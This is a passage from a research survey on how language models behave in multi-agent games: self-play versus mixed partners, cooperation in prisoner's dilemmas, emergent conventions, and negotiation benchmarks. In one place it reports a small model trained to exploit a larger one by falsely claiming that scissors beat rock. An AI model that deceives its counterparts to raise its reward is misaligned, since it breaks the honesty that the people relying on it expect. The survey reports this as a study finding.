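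A tournament then tested four agents against 62 people over 200 games. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 percent, an agent trained only to beat simulated human players scored 23 percent, and DORA scored 13 percent. The standard error was about 4 points for both versions of Diplodocus and for the agent trained against simulated humans, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the tournament alone does not clearly show which of these is stronger. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

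### Language models trained against copies

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing before they play their first training game. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested whether this changes the outcome of self-play in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. In their game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items. The players exchange messages and then privately submit their claims, and both get zero if the claims are incompatible.

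The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, trained it on the conversations that scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They used one version of the game in which each player keeps its own points and another in which both players receive the sum of their points.

| Measure | With copies | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Own points: average score, before → best | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
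| Shared points: average score, before → best | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Own points: agreement, before → after ten rounds | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Shared points: agreement, before → after ten rounds | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

Most of the gain in score carried over to people, unlike in Hanabi. But the untrained model rarely completed a deal even with itself, and it mainly learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, which helps with any partner. Whatever it learned about getting better deals from its copies did not help it with people. When Liao and colleagues looked only at games that ended in agreement and in which each player played for its own points, scores with copies still rose over the rounds of training (a correlation of 0.34), but scores with people did not (−0.04).

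Other results also suggested specialization. When players shared points, the model's scores with people peaked and then began to fall before the tenth round. Its conversations with copies had also become much longer, and some deals with people failed because they did not read its longer messages in full. In a third version, where one player's gain was the other's loss, the model became better at reaching agreements with copies but did not improve against GPT-4.

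*Breaking the Impasse* reports a similar split in a negotiation over resources. As a small model trained against itself, its training reward rose, but its win rate against a fixed version of Google's Gemini fell. The researchers attribute this to the copies behaving more and more alike. Once nearly every game ends the same way, the model has little left to learn from. They changed the training to discourage the most common outcome and reward rare ones. The average win rate against three outside models was 1 percent without training, 17 percent with an ordinary self-play method, and 32 percent with the changed training.

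Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Richelieu*, improved a language-model agent without changing its weights. Copies of the agent played Diplomacy with messages and stored summaries of what happened, which the agent could look up in similar situations later. They tested it against Cicero, an agent that Meta had trained on human games. With three Richelieu seats and four Cicero seats, the memories from self-play raised Richelieu's win rate per seat from 5.2 to 6.7 percent. Cicero won 6.1 percent per seat against the full version of Richelieu. The self-play experience therefore helped against an unfamiliar opponent, though the margin was small. Richelieu also always had at least two copies of itself at the table, so the result doesn't show how well it can gain the support of unfamiliar players.

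### Greed, generosity and reciprocity

Speaking a common language doesn't make a model cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families on games that reward short-term selfishness. In one game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins over several rounds. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more coins than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both players do best over time if they report their hands honestly and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins.

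After ordinary self-play training, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then each demanded all the coins. The researchers also trained a generous version, which received both players' points as its reward, and a reciprocal version, which used Advantage Alignment. This method encourages actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well and discourages them when it has been doing badly. Each cell of the table below gives the row player's average points per round.

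| | Partner is greedy | Partner is generous | Partner is reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Generous | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocal | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

The generous version scores highest with its own copy, so a same-model test would have ranked it first, but it scores lowest against a greedy partner. The reciprocal version scores somewhat lower with its own copy but is better protected against greedy partners.

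Piche and colleagues also trained a small model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which they set to low reasoning effort and did not train. The small model learned to exploit the larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. When they trained a new model against a fixed reciprocal agent, it learned to cooperate because cheating no longer increased its reward.

The reciprocal agents trained against their own earlier versions as well as the latest copy. In a related game without messages, leaving out the earlier versions cut the average score from 111 to 83, about what greedy players earn. Even with the full method, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

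### Different language models on one Hanabi team

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Hanabi. They first used teams made up of copies of the same model, without training the models on the game. In one setting, each copy had to keep its own notes on what every player knew. Teams of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points here, and teams of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3.

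The researchers then teamed one Grok 3 Mini with one to four copies of o4-mini. The mixed teams' average fell between those two scores. Even when Grok 3 Mini took only a fifth of the turns, the team gained about 1.7 points. There was no collapse like the one from 24 points to 2.5, although Ramesh and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

Hu and colleagues tested agents that had developed signals over many training games with copies of themselves, whereas Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini had no such training in this experiment. The result suggests that the two models' ordinary habits are reasonably compatible. It doesn't show that those habits would stay compatible if each model trained against itself. The stronger player's skill could also have hidden some miscommunication in the mixed teams.

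### Why language models seem to lose less

One hypothesis is that human text gives language models a common set of conventions. An agent trained from scratch has to develop a meaning for every signal, whereas a language model and its partner both start with the ordinary meaning of a sentence like "I want the two hats." Liao and colleagues also suggest that playing against a copy may be a little like playing against a varied group, because the models learned from many people's writing and can take on different personas.

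They also offer a simpler explanation: ten rounds of training may have been too few for the model to become overly suited to itself. The decline with people before the tenth round is a reason to take this seriously. A third possibility is that the language models' scores had less room to fall with an unfamiliar partner. The Hanabi agents reached 24 points partly through private signals, while the best language models reach about 15 to 18 even with a fuller prompt. A team that mostly takes hints literally also has fewer conventions to get wrong.

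The evidence that shared text helps is therefore suggestive at best. The Diplomacy agent started from human play but drifted away from it in later training. The models in Trust-and-Split remained perfectly understandable but lost their willingness to cooperate. Human text may do more to keep models understandable than to keep them cooperative.

A direct test would train the same language model several times with different random seeds, let each resulting agent play itself for much longer, and regularly pair the agents with one another and with people. Piche and colleagues had eight runs of each method but paired runs only when they shared a seed, so a reciprocal agent's score with "itself" comes from playing a copy from the same run. It could still fail with a reciprocal agent from another run, as DORA did. Ramesh and colleagues tested one pair of models in only one direction and ran no games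 in which a lone o4-mini joined a team of Grok 3 Minis. The reverse might give a different result, because in Diplomacy, swapping which agent played alone changed the lone agent's score from 11.0 to 1.1 percent.

The largest gap in these studies is that none of them placed a single language model trained by self-play among unfamiliar agents that could talk to one another and form an alliance against it. In the two-player games, a partner can refuse a deal but can't make one with anyone else. Richelieu faced six different agents in a separate set of games, but those games had no messages.

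## How alike copies and different models behave

Copies of a model share a policy, but they can still act differently because every reply involves chance. Developers train different models on much of the same text, so those models can also act alike. Several experiments directly measure how alike models act, mostly in games much simpler than a negotiation.

### How often two players match

Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 language models and a group of people tasks such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. In one version, any valid answer would do. In another, players earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as a second player of their own kind, and in a third, only if they gave a different one. The researchers measured the agreement rate, the probability that two independent players give the same answer.

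How often two language models agree depends on their answer probabilities. If model A gives answer k with probability p_k, two copies of A agree with probability Σ p_k². If model B gives the same answer with probability q_k, A and B agree with probability Σ p_k q_k. Suppose A names Paris 80 percent of the time and London 20 percent, while B names Paris 60 percent of the time and Tokyo 40 percent. Two copies of A agree 68 percent of the time, two copies of B 52 percent, and A and B 48 percent, so B matches its own copy only slightly more often than it matches A.

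| Players earn a reward for | Agreement between copies of a model | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the same answer | 72% | 31% |
| Giving different answers | 27% | 3.5% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at choosing the same answer and much worse at choosing different ones. Even without a reward for matching, all 16 models matched their own copies more often than people matched each other. Making the models' draws more random reduced clashes when the players needed to differ, but also reduced matches when they needed to agree. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

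Ballestero and colleagues also told some models that they faced an identical copy and others that they faced another person. The models discussed this in their written reasoning, but on average it had little effect on their answers. This suggests that the answers came more from shared habits than from reasoning about similarity. However, the most obvious answer is a sensible choice in a matching game whoever the partner is. A belief about the partner can matter much more in a prisoner's dilemma.

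### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in five games, mainly a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Players got 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing. The researchers told each model in the prompt that the other agent's decision-making was X percent similar to its own, meaning how the two reason about the same strategic problem. They also told it that both agents had the same information and were trying to maximize their own points. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten replies at each level. In these first tests, they chose the similarity score themselves rather than calculating it by comparing real players.

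When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the score, the models behaved in very different ways:

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 |
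| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most often (70 percent) at a score of 80, then fell back to 0 percent |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two actions at every score and cooperated slightly more as it rose |

At a score of 100, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other player did, and that a player reasoning the same way would also defect. This is close to Lewis's view of the dilemma, while the six models in the first row acted more like Hofstadter's superrational players.

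In this game, the threshold for switching is 75 percent if a player expects a partner who doesn't match it to do the opposite, and 50 percent if it expects such a partner simply to defect. The observed switch at 60 to 80 percent is compatible with either expectation, or with a mixture. The earlier 5/7 threshold is also close to that range, but it came from a game with different payoffs.

Another version of the game separates them better. It adds 3 points to what each player receives when the other cooperates, which lowers the two thresholds to 60 and 20 percent. In this version and one with 7 extra points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10 and 30 percent. This fits the expectation that a partner who doesn't match will defect, which was also the most common assumption in the models' written reasoning.

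Some of the cooperation did not come from this kind of calculation, since Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the researchers mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. When the researchers described the players as, say, 20 percent different instead of 80 percent similar, Gemini's behavior hardly changed, but Claude stopped cooperating and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. When the models were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized that it was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100.

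A mention of similarity may work as a friendly cue for some models, whether or not it is informative. Describing the players as alike in a negotiation study's instructions could therefore increase cooperation for that reason alone.

The effect was weaker in a three-player game where each player could put one point into a pool, which grew by half and was then split equally. Gemini still cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60, but DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42 percent, and Claude did not cooperate at all. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each partner has a 50 percent chance of following a player's decision, both will follow only 25 percent of the time. But each contribution returns half a point to everyone regardless of what the third player does, so the threshold under their theory is still 50 percent, and most of the models were more cautious than the theory implies.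 These results give little reason to expect that a belief in similarity would hold together an alliance of several Diplomacy players.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

Models in negotiation studies rarely receive a similarity score and are more likely to learn their opponent's name. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) compared what models do when a prompt describes the opponent as "another AI agent" and when it identifies the opponent by the model's own name.

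The game lasted 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 percent and the players shared it equally. With two players, each contributed point therefore returned 0.8 points to each player. The pair earned the most when both contributed everything, but a player could always earn more in a single round by contributing nothing. Each model received instructions to prioritize the collective welfare, instructions to prioritize its own payoff, or only the rules.

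In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, even when the prompt falsely named each model as its own opponent. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told it was playing itself.

| Model | Study 1, both collective | Study 1, both selfish | Study 2, both collective | Study 2, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
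| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In Study 1, a model that saw its own name gave less under the collective instruction and more under the selfish one. When models received only the rules, the differences were half a point or less. Every model except Llama 4 showed gaps of 2 to 3 points in the first round, before the players had any history to react to. Long and Teplica suggest that a model with collective instructions may become wary of exploitation by an equally capable opponent, but the models' written reasoning seldom discussed playing against themselves.

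The second study reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning before each choice. The effects shrank, and several changed direction. The repeated reminders may have caused part of the original effect. Sonnet 4 had sometimes remarked on them, and in one game it counted them up to a "SEVENTH reminder".

The third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. Under the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 now gave as much as 2.5 points more when the prompt named it, Llama 4 gave as much as 1.5 points more, and Qwen3 gave more in the first five rounds. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Under the selfish instruction, Qwen3 gave more when named, Llama 4 gave less, and Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

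The collective instruction thus had the opposite effect from the one in Study 1. The third study also had larger groups and different prompts, so the reversal does not show that real copies respond better to being told they are copies. A model's name can clearly change how it plays, but the size and direction of the change vary too much to correct for in other studies. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving model names out of the prompt.

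### Conventions in groups of copies

The players in these experiments started with their own habits, but groups can also develop new ones. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with the naming game, which researchers had already used with people. At each step, the software picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24. Each chooses a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, but its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger group.

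With each of the four models the researchers tested, the whole population settled on a single name. For three of the models this took about 15 rounds, where a round is as many encounters as there are agents. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. A group of copies can therefore develop a convention during the game that would look to a newcomer like a prior agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, even in models that showed no preference at the start. Agents running Llama 3.1, for example, chose M over Q 50.8 percent of the time when their memory was empty. After a match they nearly always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched to their partner's. A preference for M appeared after two mismatches. Agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 84.8 percent of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only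 45.1 percent of the time. More agents therefore used M in their next encounter, which made M more likely to succeed and spread.

Two models can give similar first answers and still lead their groups to different conventions. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size. Given the words "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical initial preferences, but groups running Qwen or Phi settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

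Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs, groups of ten in 72 percent, and groups of 1,000 in practically all of them. One combination of model and word pair gave a certain outcome with only two agents, while another needed about 10,000. A test with two copies may therefore be a poor predictor of how seven will behave.

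Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different name from the one the group had settled on. In theory and in experiments with people, a committed minority can overturn a convention once it is large enough, and one such experiment put the tipping point at 25 percent. In groups of language models, the tipping point ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which name the group was using. Groups of copies would therefore differ widely in how readily they adapt to a newcomer that never changes its choice.

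Critics have argued that results like these could come from models having read about the naming game during training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the use of a standard design, which makes it possible to compare the models with people and with existing theory. Prior knowledge of the game might explain why the groups reach agreement at all, but it less naturally explains why groups running different models prefer opposite words.

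### A thousand agents follow the majority

News reports in August 2026 described groups of 1,000 AI agents that agreed without being told to. The reports were based on *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), published in Science Advances in 2026. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z". The software picks one agent at a time, shows it all the other agents' opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory and get no reward for agreeing.

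Let m be the difference between the two camps as a share of the group. If 60 of 100 agents support k, then m is 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for nearly all of their ten models, the probability that an agent chooses k is close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the larger camp. An agent in this example chooses k 55 percent of the time with β = 0.5 and 77 percent of the time with β = 3, in which case the majority soon grows. If β is below 1, the group stays divided. Full agreement requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group size, or roughly 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

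For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each model has a size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. They compare these limits with the size of human social groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests a more ordinary cause, that models have trouble spotting a narrow majority in a long list. In its tests, agents followed large majorities at every group size but responded less to narrow ones as the group grew. However, De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks.

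Neither explanation has much to do with trust. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no practical consequences to consider. In Diplomacy, by contrast, a player who joins the majority may lose its country.

None of these studies of conventions mixed models within a population. Both naming-game studies used one model per population, and De Marzo and colleagues describe their groups as running on a single model. The committed minorities are the closest to a second model, but they were agents with a fixed answer, whereas a second language model would adapt to the group as the group adapted to it.

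The formula for majority-following allows a guess about mixed groups. If each model kept its own β, a large group would start to favor one side whenever the average β was above 1. A group with equal numbers of agents at β = 3 and β = 0.5 has an average of 1.75, so it would favor one side even though a large group of only the β = 0.5 agents would not. If this is right, a mixed group can conform without its members sharing a policy.

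### Whether a different model is an independent player

Researchers often replace copies with other models to get independent opponents. How well this works depends on how similar the models are. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured this similarity inside 23 models. They gave every model the same texts and recorded the internal activity each text produced. They then used centered kernel alignment to score, from 0 to 1, how similarly two models arrange the texts relative to one another.

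All 276 pairs, including each model with its own copy, then played four cooperation games. In one of them, Divide a Dollar, two players each demand part of a dollar for five rounds. They get what they ask for if the demands add up to a dollar or less, and otherwise both get nothing. In another, one player gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the secret word. More similar pairs cooperated more. In the guessing game, the most similar pairs were predicted to get about 66 percent more words right than the least similar.

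The analysis adjusted for each model's general tendencies, so it comes close to isolating the pairing term, g_ij, in the earlier formula. It suggests that cooperation rises with the similarity between two models, and that the bonus for meeting a copy is the extreme case. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers could not make two models more alike and measure the effect. Similarity in the models' early layers, which are closest to the raw text, predicted cooperation best. This fits the idea that models work together better when they process words in the same way.

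Models from the same family tended to be more similar, but the least similar pair of all, with a score of 0.106, was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

Other researchers compare models' answers. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often agree simply because both are right, so their mistakes are more informative than their overall agreement. If a question has three wrong options and two unrelated models both pick one at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. Ballestero and colleagues cite two papers from 2025. They cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and others, as finding that models' wrong answers are highly correlated, and *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and others, as showing that responses to open-ended prompts are often very similar, both across repeated samples from one model and between different models.

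These results are a reason not to assume that two models are unrelated, but they don't show that the models bargain alike, because a negotiator responds to payoffs, a role and a history of offers, none of which appear in an exam question. In Sadab and colleagues' fundraising game, different models gave away very different amounts as the holder. Ballestero and colleagues also mention a bargaining study by Imas and others (2025), which found no evidence that negotiations conducted through AI were more uniform than those between people. The groups that chose "her" and "his" also show that models with similar first answers can grow apart once they interact.

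Kundu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they replaced their invented scores with measured ones. They compared five models' answers on four tests, told each pair its similarity score, and had them play the prisoner's dilemma. An average payoff of 1 would mean that everyone defected, and 2 that everyone cooperated. The average was 1.73 when the scores came from a test of moral choices, and 1.02 when they came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models' answers differed widely. The same models played in both cases, so the measured similarity of two models depends on the test used to compare them.

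Similar agents also don't always reach agreement. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents with conflicting interests negotiated over a regulation for up to 15 turns, and an authority decided whatever they left open. In the main experiments, all five agents came from one model family. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended with no agreement. Most ended in a deal when each agent kept short notes on concessions and open issues. Each agent had its own private goals, and copies that reason alike can all hold out for the same reason.

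Different models therefore have different policies, but those policies are not necessarily independent. Six models from six developers may behave like fewer than six different partners, and the number could vary from game to game. To estimate it, researchers could present every model with the same set of offers saved from real negotiations. Shared mistakes would be more informative than agreement on good offers, which any sensible player should accept. Suppose 40 of the offers are worth less than the player's outside option, and two models each wrongly accept ten of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would on average accept only two or three of the same bad offers. If they accepted nine of the same ones, a persuasive tactic that worked on one model would probably work on the other, and beating both would be little more impressive than beating one twice.

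## Two-party games played with copies and with other models

Researchers can test how much a negotiation result depends on the use of copies by having a model play the same two-player game with a copy and with a different model, keeping everything else the same. Both the joint gain and the way the players divide it may change. Same-model games can measure the joint gain, but a model that plays both roles against its copy always receives half of it on average. A study that reports joint gains for copies and shares for mixed pairs therefore changes both the partner and the measure, which makes it hard to tell what effect the new partner had.

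### A rental agreement with both kinds of partner

Davidson and colleagues ran this kind of comparison early on. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere negotiated with copies of themselves and with one another for up to ten rounds. In the simplest games, they had only one term to settle. On some terms, such as the rent, the two sides' interests were opposed. On others, such as the length of the lease, they coincided. The researchers report these single-term games separately for both seat plans, so the agreement rates are directly comparable:

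| Model | Opposed interests: with copies | Opposed interests: with other models | Shared interests: with copies | Shared interests: with other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 88% | 55% | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 59% | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 57% | 69% | 65% |
| Chat-Bison (Google) | 35% | 49% | 46% | 62% |
| Command (Cohere) | 10% | 52% | 60% | 55% |
| Average | 52% | 54% | 62% | 58% |

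Pairing models with different models instead of copies of themselves hardly changed the averages across models, but it made the models' individual results much more similar. When the players had opposed interests, models' agreement rates ranged from 10 to 88 percent with copies and only from 49 to 59 percent with different models. Some narrowing is inevitable because each negotiation between two models counts toward both models' rates. A model that rarely reaches a deal lowers its partners' rates, and they raise its own. Some of the figures for copies are also very uncertain, with standard errors of up to 20 percentage points.

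Davidson and colleagues found that, across all their games combined, including those with two terms, every model except Claude 2 reached agreement more often with a different model than with a copy of itself. There was no such general increase in the single-term games.

The average joint gain across the five models hardly changed either, at 82 percent of the maximum with copies and 81 percent with other models. When both sides want the same thing, they receive the same payoff, so the payoff from completed deals measures how much value they created. GPT-4 fell from 99 percent with copies to 87 percent with other models, while Claude 2 rose from 61 to 78 percent.

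Because the two sides had opposed interests, every model necessarily averaged a 50 percent share in its completed deals with copies. Against other models, GPT-3.5 got 61 percent, Claude 2 got 52, GPT-4 got 46, and the remaining two got 45 each. GPT-3.5 had only the third-highest agreement rate with its copies, and its same-model results could not have shown that it was the best at claiming value.

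The partner also affected behavior that had little to do with bargaining. GPT-4 always kept its private notes within the word limit when it played a copy, but did so only 78 percent of the time with other models. Claude 2's rate rose from 8 percent with a copy to 37 percent with other models. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so a wordy partner may make a concise model wordy too.

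### One defector in a pair

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tested four open models, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion and 72 billion. Each model played four simple games against its copy and against each of the other three models in both seats, giving 12 ordered pairings of different models. The models chose moves in one of three modes, either naming an action directly, reasoning step by step first, or reasoning privately first. The researchers ran each combination of pairing, game and mode ten times, with 50 rounds per run.

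One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier example, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection pays 1. To summarize a run, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how far the players' choices were from mutual defection, the only equilibrium (in full, Nash equilibrium) of the one-shot game. If the players cooperate in fractions c_A and c_B of the rounds, the distance works out as

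d = √(2c_A² + 2c_B²)

It is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. When the models named their actions directly, the results were as follows:

| Pair | Distance from mutual defection |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the 8B model | 0.04 |
| Two copies of any larger model | 2.00 |
| Two different larger models | 2.00 |
| The 8B model and any larger model | 0.07 to 0.09 |

The larger models cooperated in every round with their copies and with each other, including in pairs from different developers. But when any of them played the 8B model, neither player cooperated in more than about three of the 50 rounds on average (a distance of 0.09). Two larger models earned a combined 300 points over a run, while a pair that included the 8B model earned little more than 100.

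Cooperation falls because the small model defects from the start and the larger model soon defects in return. This is a sound choice for the larger model, since defecting protects its score and continuing to cooperate would earn it nothing. Neither player needs to recognize the other as a different model. Mixing models does not in itself destroy cooperation, so a fall in cooperation after a swap may reflect one partner's habits.

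Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this effect contagious and say it occurs in "mixed-model populations", but they tested only pairs, so the contagion is from one player to its partner. Testing whether one defector would cause two larger models to stop cooperating with each other would require a game with at least three players.

### Cooperation that depends on a word

The larger models' cooperation depended heavily on the names of the actions, even though it looks like trust. The researchers had copies play the same kind of dilemma with different wording. The table gives the first player's cooperation rate.

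| Presentation of the game | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as a prisoner's dilemma, with the actions Cooperate and Defect | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Not named, with the actions Cooperate and Defect | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Not named, with the actions Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models no longer cooperated reliably. They cooperated at most 39 percent of the time, less often than the small model. The pairings between different models used the named version of the game, so with another wording, a different model might have disrupted cooperation, or none might have.

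Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the models with the logit lens, a method that turns a model's internal activity after each layer into a provisional answer. For about three quarters of the small model's layers, the provisional answer was to defect. The probability of cooperating then jumped to 95 percent, before the last layer cut it to 39 percent. In the 70B model, the probability made the same late jump, to 97 percent, and the last layer cut it only to 82 percent. The researchers could move the small model's probability of cooperating anywhere between 0 and 92.5 percent by changing one component of its internal activity. The late jump disappeared when they removed the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

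They argue that the size of the last cut matches how the models behave when they reason step by step, but their results contradict this. With step-by-step reasoning, the 70B model had a distance of 0.00 from equilibrium, which means constant defection on the paper's scale, although the paper at one point describes it as full cooperation. The evidence that the wording triggers cooperation doesn't depend on that argument. The result does mean that cooperation between large copies was fragile, since asking the 70B model to reason first ended it. When different models played each other, step-by-step reasoning also weakened the cooperation between the larger models and the collapse caused by the small model.

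The four models also shared a convention in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to attend the same event but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. When the models named their actions directly, 11 of the 12 mixed pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, which favored the player in the first seat, whichever model sat there. Different models therefore coordinated about as well as copies did. Opera was also the first option listed, so the models may have favored either the first seat or the first option. A study that never swapped the seats could have mistaken the first player's advantage for bargaining skill.

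### Joint gains with copies, shares against rivals

PieArena, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built from business-school exercises, uses more realistic negotiations. Each of its 13 models played 20 negotiations against a copy of itself. Each ordered pair of different models negotiated six times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 2,808 negotiations with one version of the agents.

The same-model games used SnyderMed, in which a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. The researchers divided each deal's joint gain by the largest possible joint gain. Twenty-three pairs of business students averaged 0.874. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800. Both differences from the students were statistically significant. These averages cover only completed deals. Grok 3 Mini averaged 0.902, slightly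 above the students, but four of its 20 negotiations produced no valid agreement. If those counted as zero, its average would be about 0.72.

For games between different models, Zhu and colleagues used three other scenarios. Hire Talent is a job-offer negotiation similar to SnyderMed, but a separate exercise. In IP License, an inventor licenses a product that may not win regulatory approval. In Service Quote, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a price. Their results include no scenario played both between copies of one model and between different models.

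The measure changes as well, because the ranking of models uses only their shares of the joint gain. It gives each model i a skill score θ_i and predicts the share of the first side as

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = θ_i − θ_j + γx + φ_s

Here x is +1 if the first side speaks first and −1 if it speaks second, γ is the effect of speaking first, and φ_s is the advantage of the first side's role in scenario s. Actual shares vary around this prediction. The method finds the scores that best fit all the negotiations at once, so their order does not affect the result.

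Across the three scenarios, GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.222, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 had the lowest, −0.357. The formula predicts that GPT-5 would take about 64 percent of the gain against ERNIE 4.5 if neither had an advantage from role or speaking order. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage, leaving the first speaker with about 47 percent against an equally skilled model. Role mattered much more: in Service Quote, the side with the better role would get about 62 percent against an equally skilled model, almost as much as the best model would get against the worst.

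When a model plays its copy, θ_i − θ_j is zero, so same-model games add nothing to the skill scores. The formula also has no term like g, which represents the effect of a particular pairing in the earlier payoff decomposition. If one model did very well against another's style, the method would count that success toward the first model's general score.

The next table compares results for some of the models without extra tools. Ranks are out of 13.

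| Model | Joint gain with copies (SnyderMed) | Rank by joint gain | Rank by share in Hire Talent | Rank by share in Service Quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.902 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 13 | 10 | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 created less value with its copy than most models did with theirs, but it ranked first in Hire Talent. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 was within the margin of error. It might be better at claiming value than at creating it, or it might negotiate better with other models than with itself. The difference could also come from the scenario, since the same model did much worse in the price game. To separate these explanations, researchers could have different models play SnyderMed, or have copies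 play Hire Talent, and report joint gains for both. Zhu and colleagues recorded the joint gain in every negotiation, so part of the necessary data already exists.

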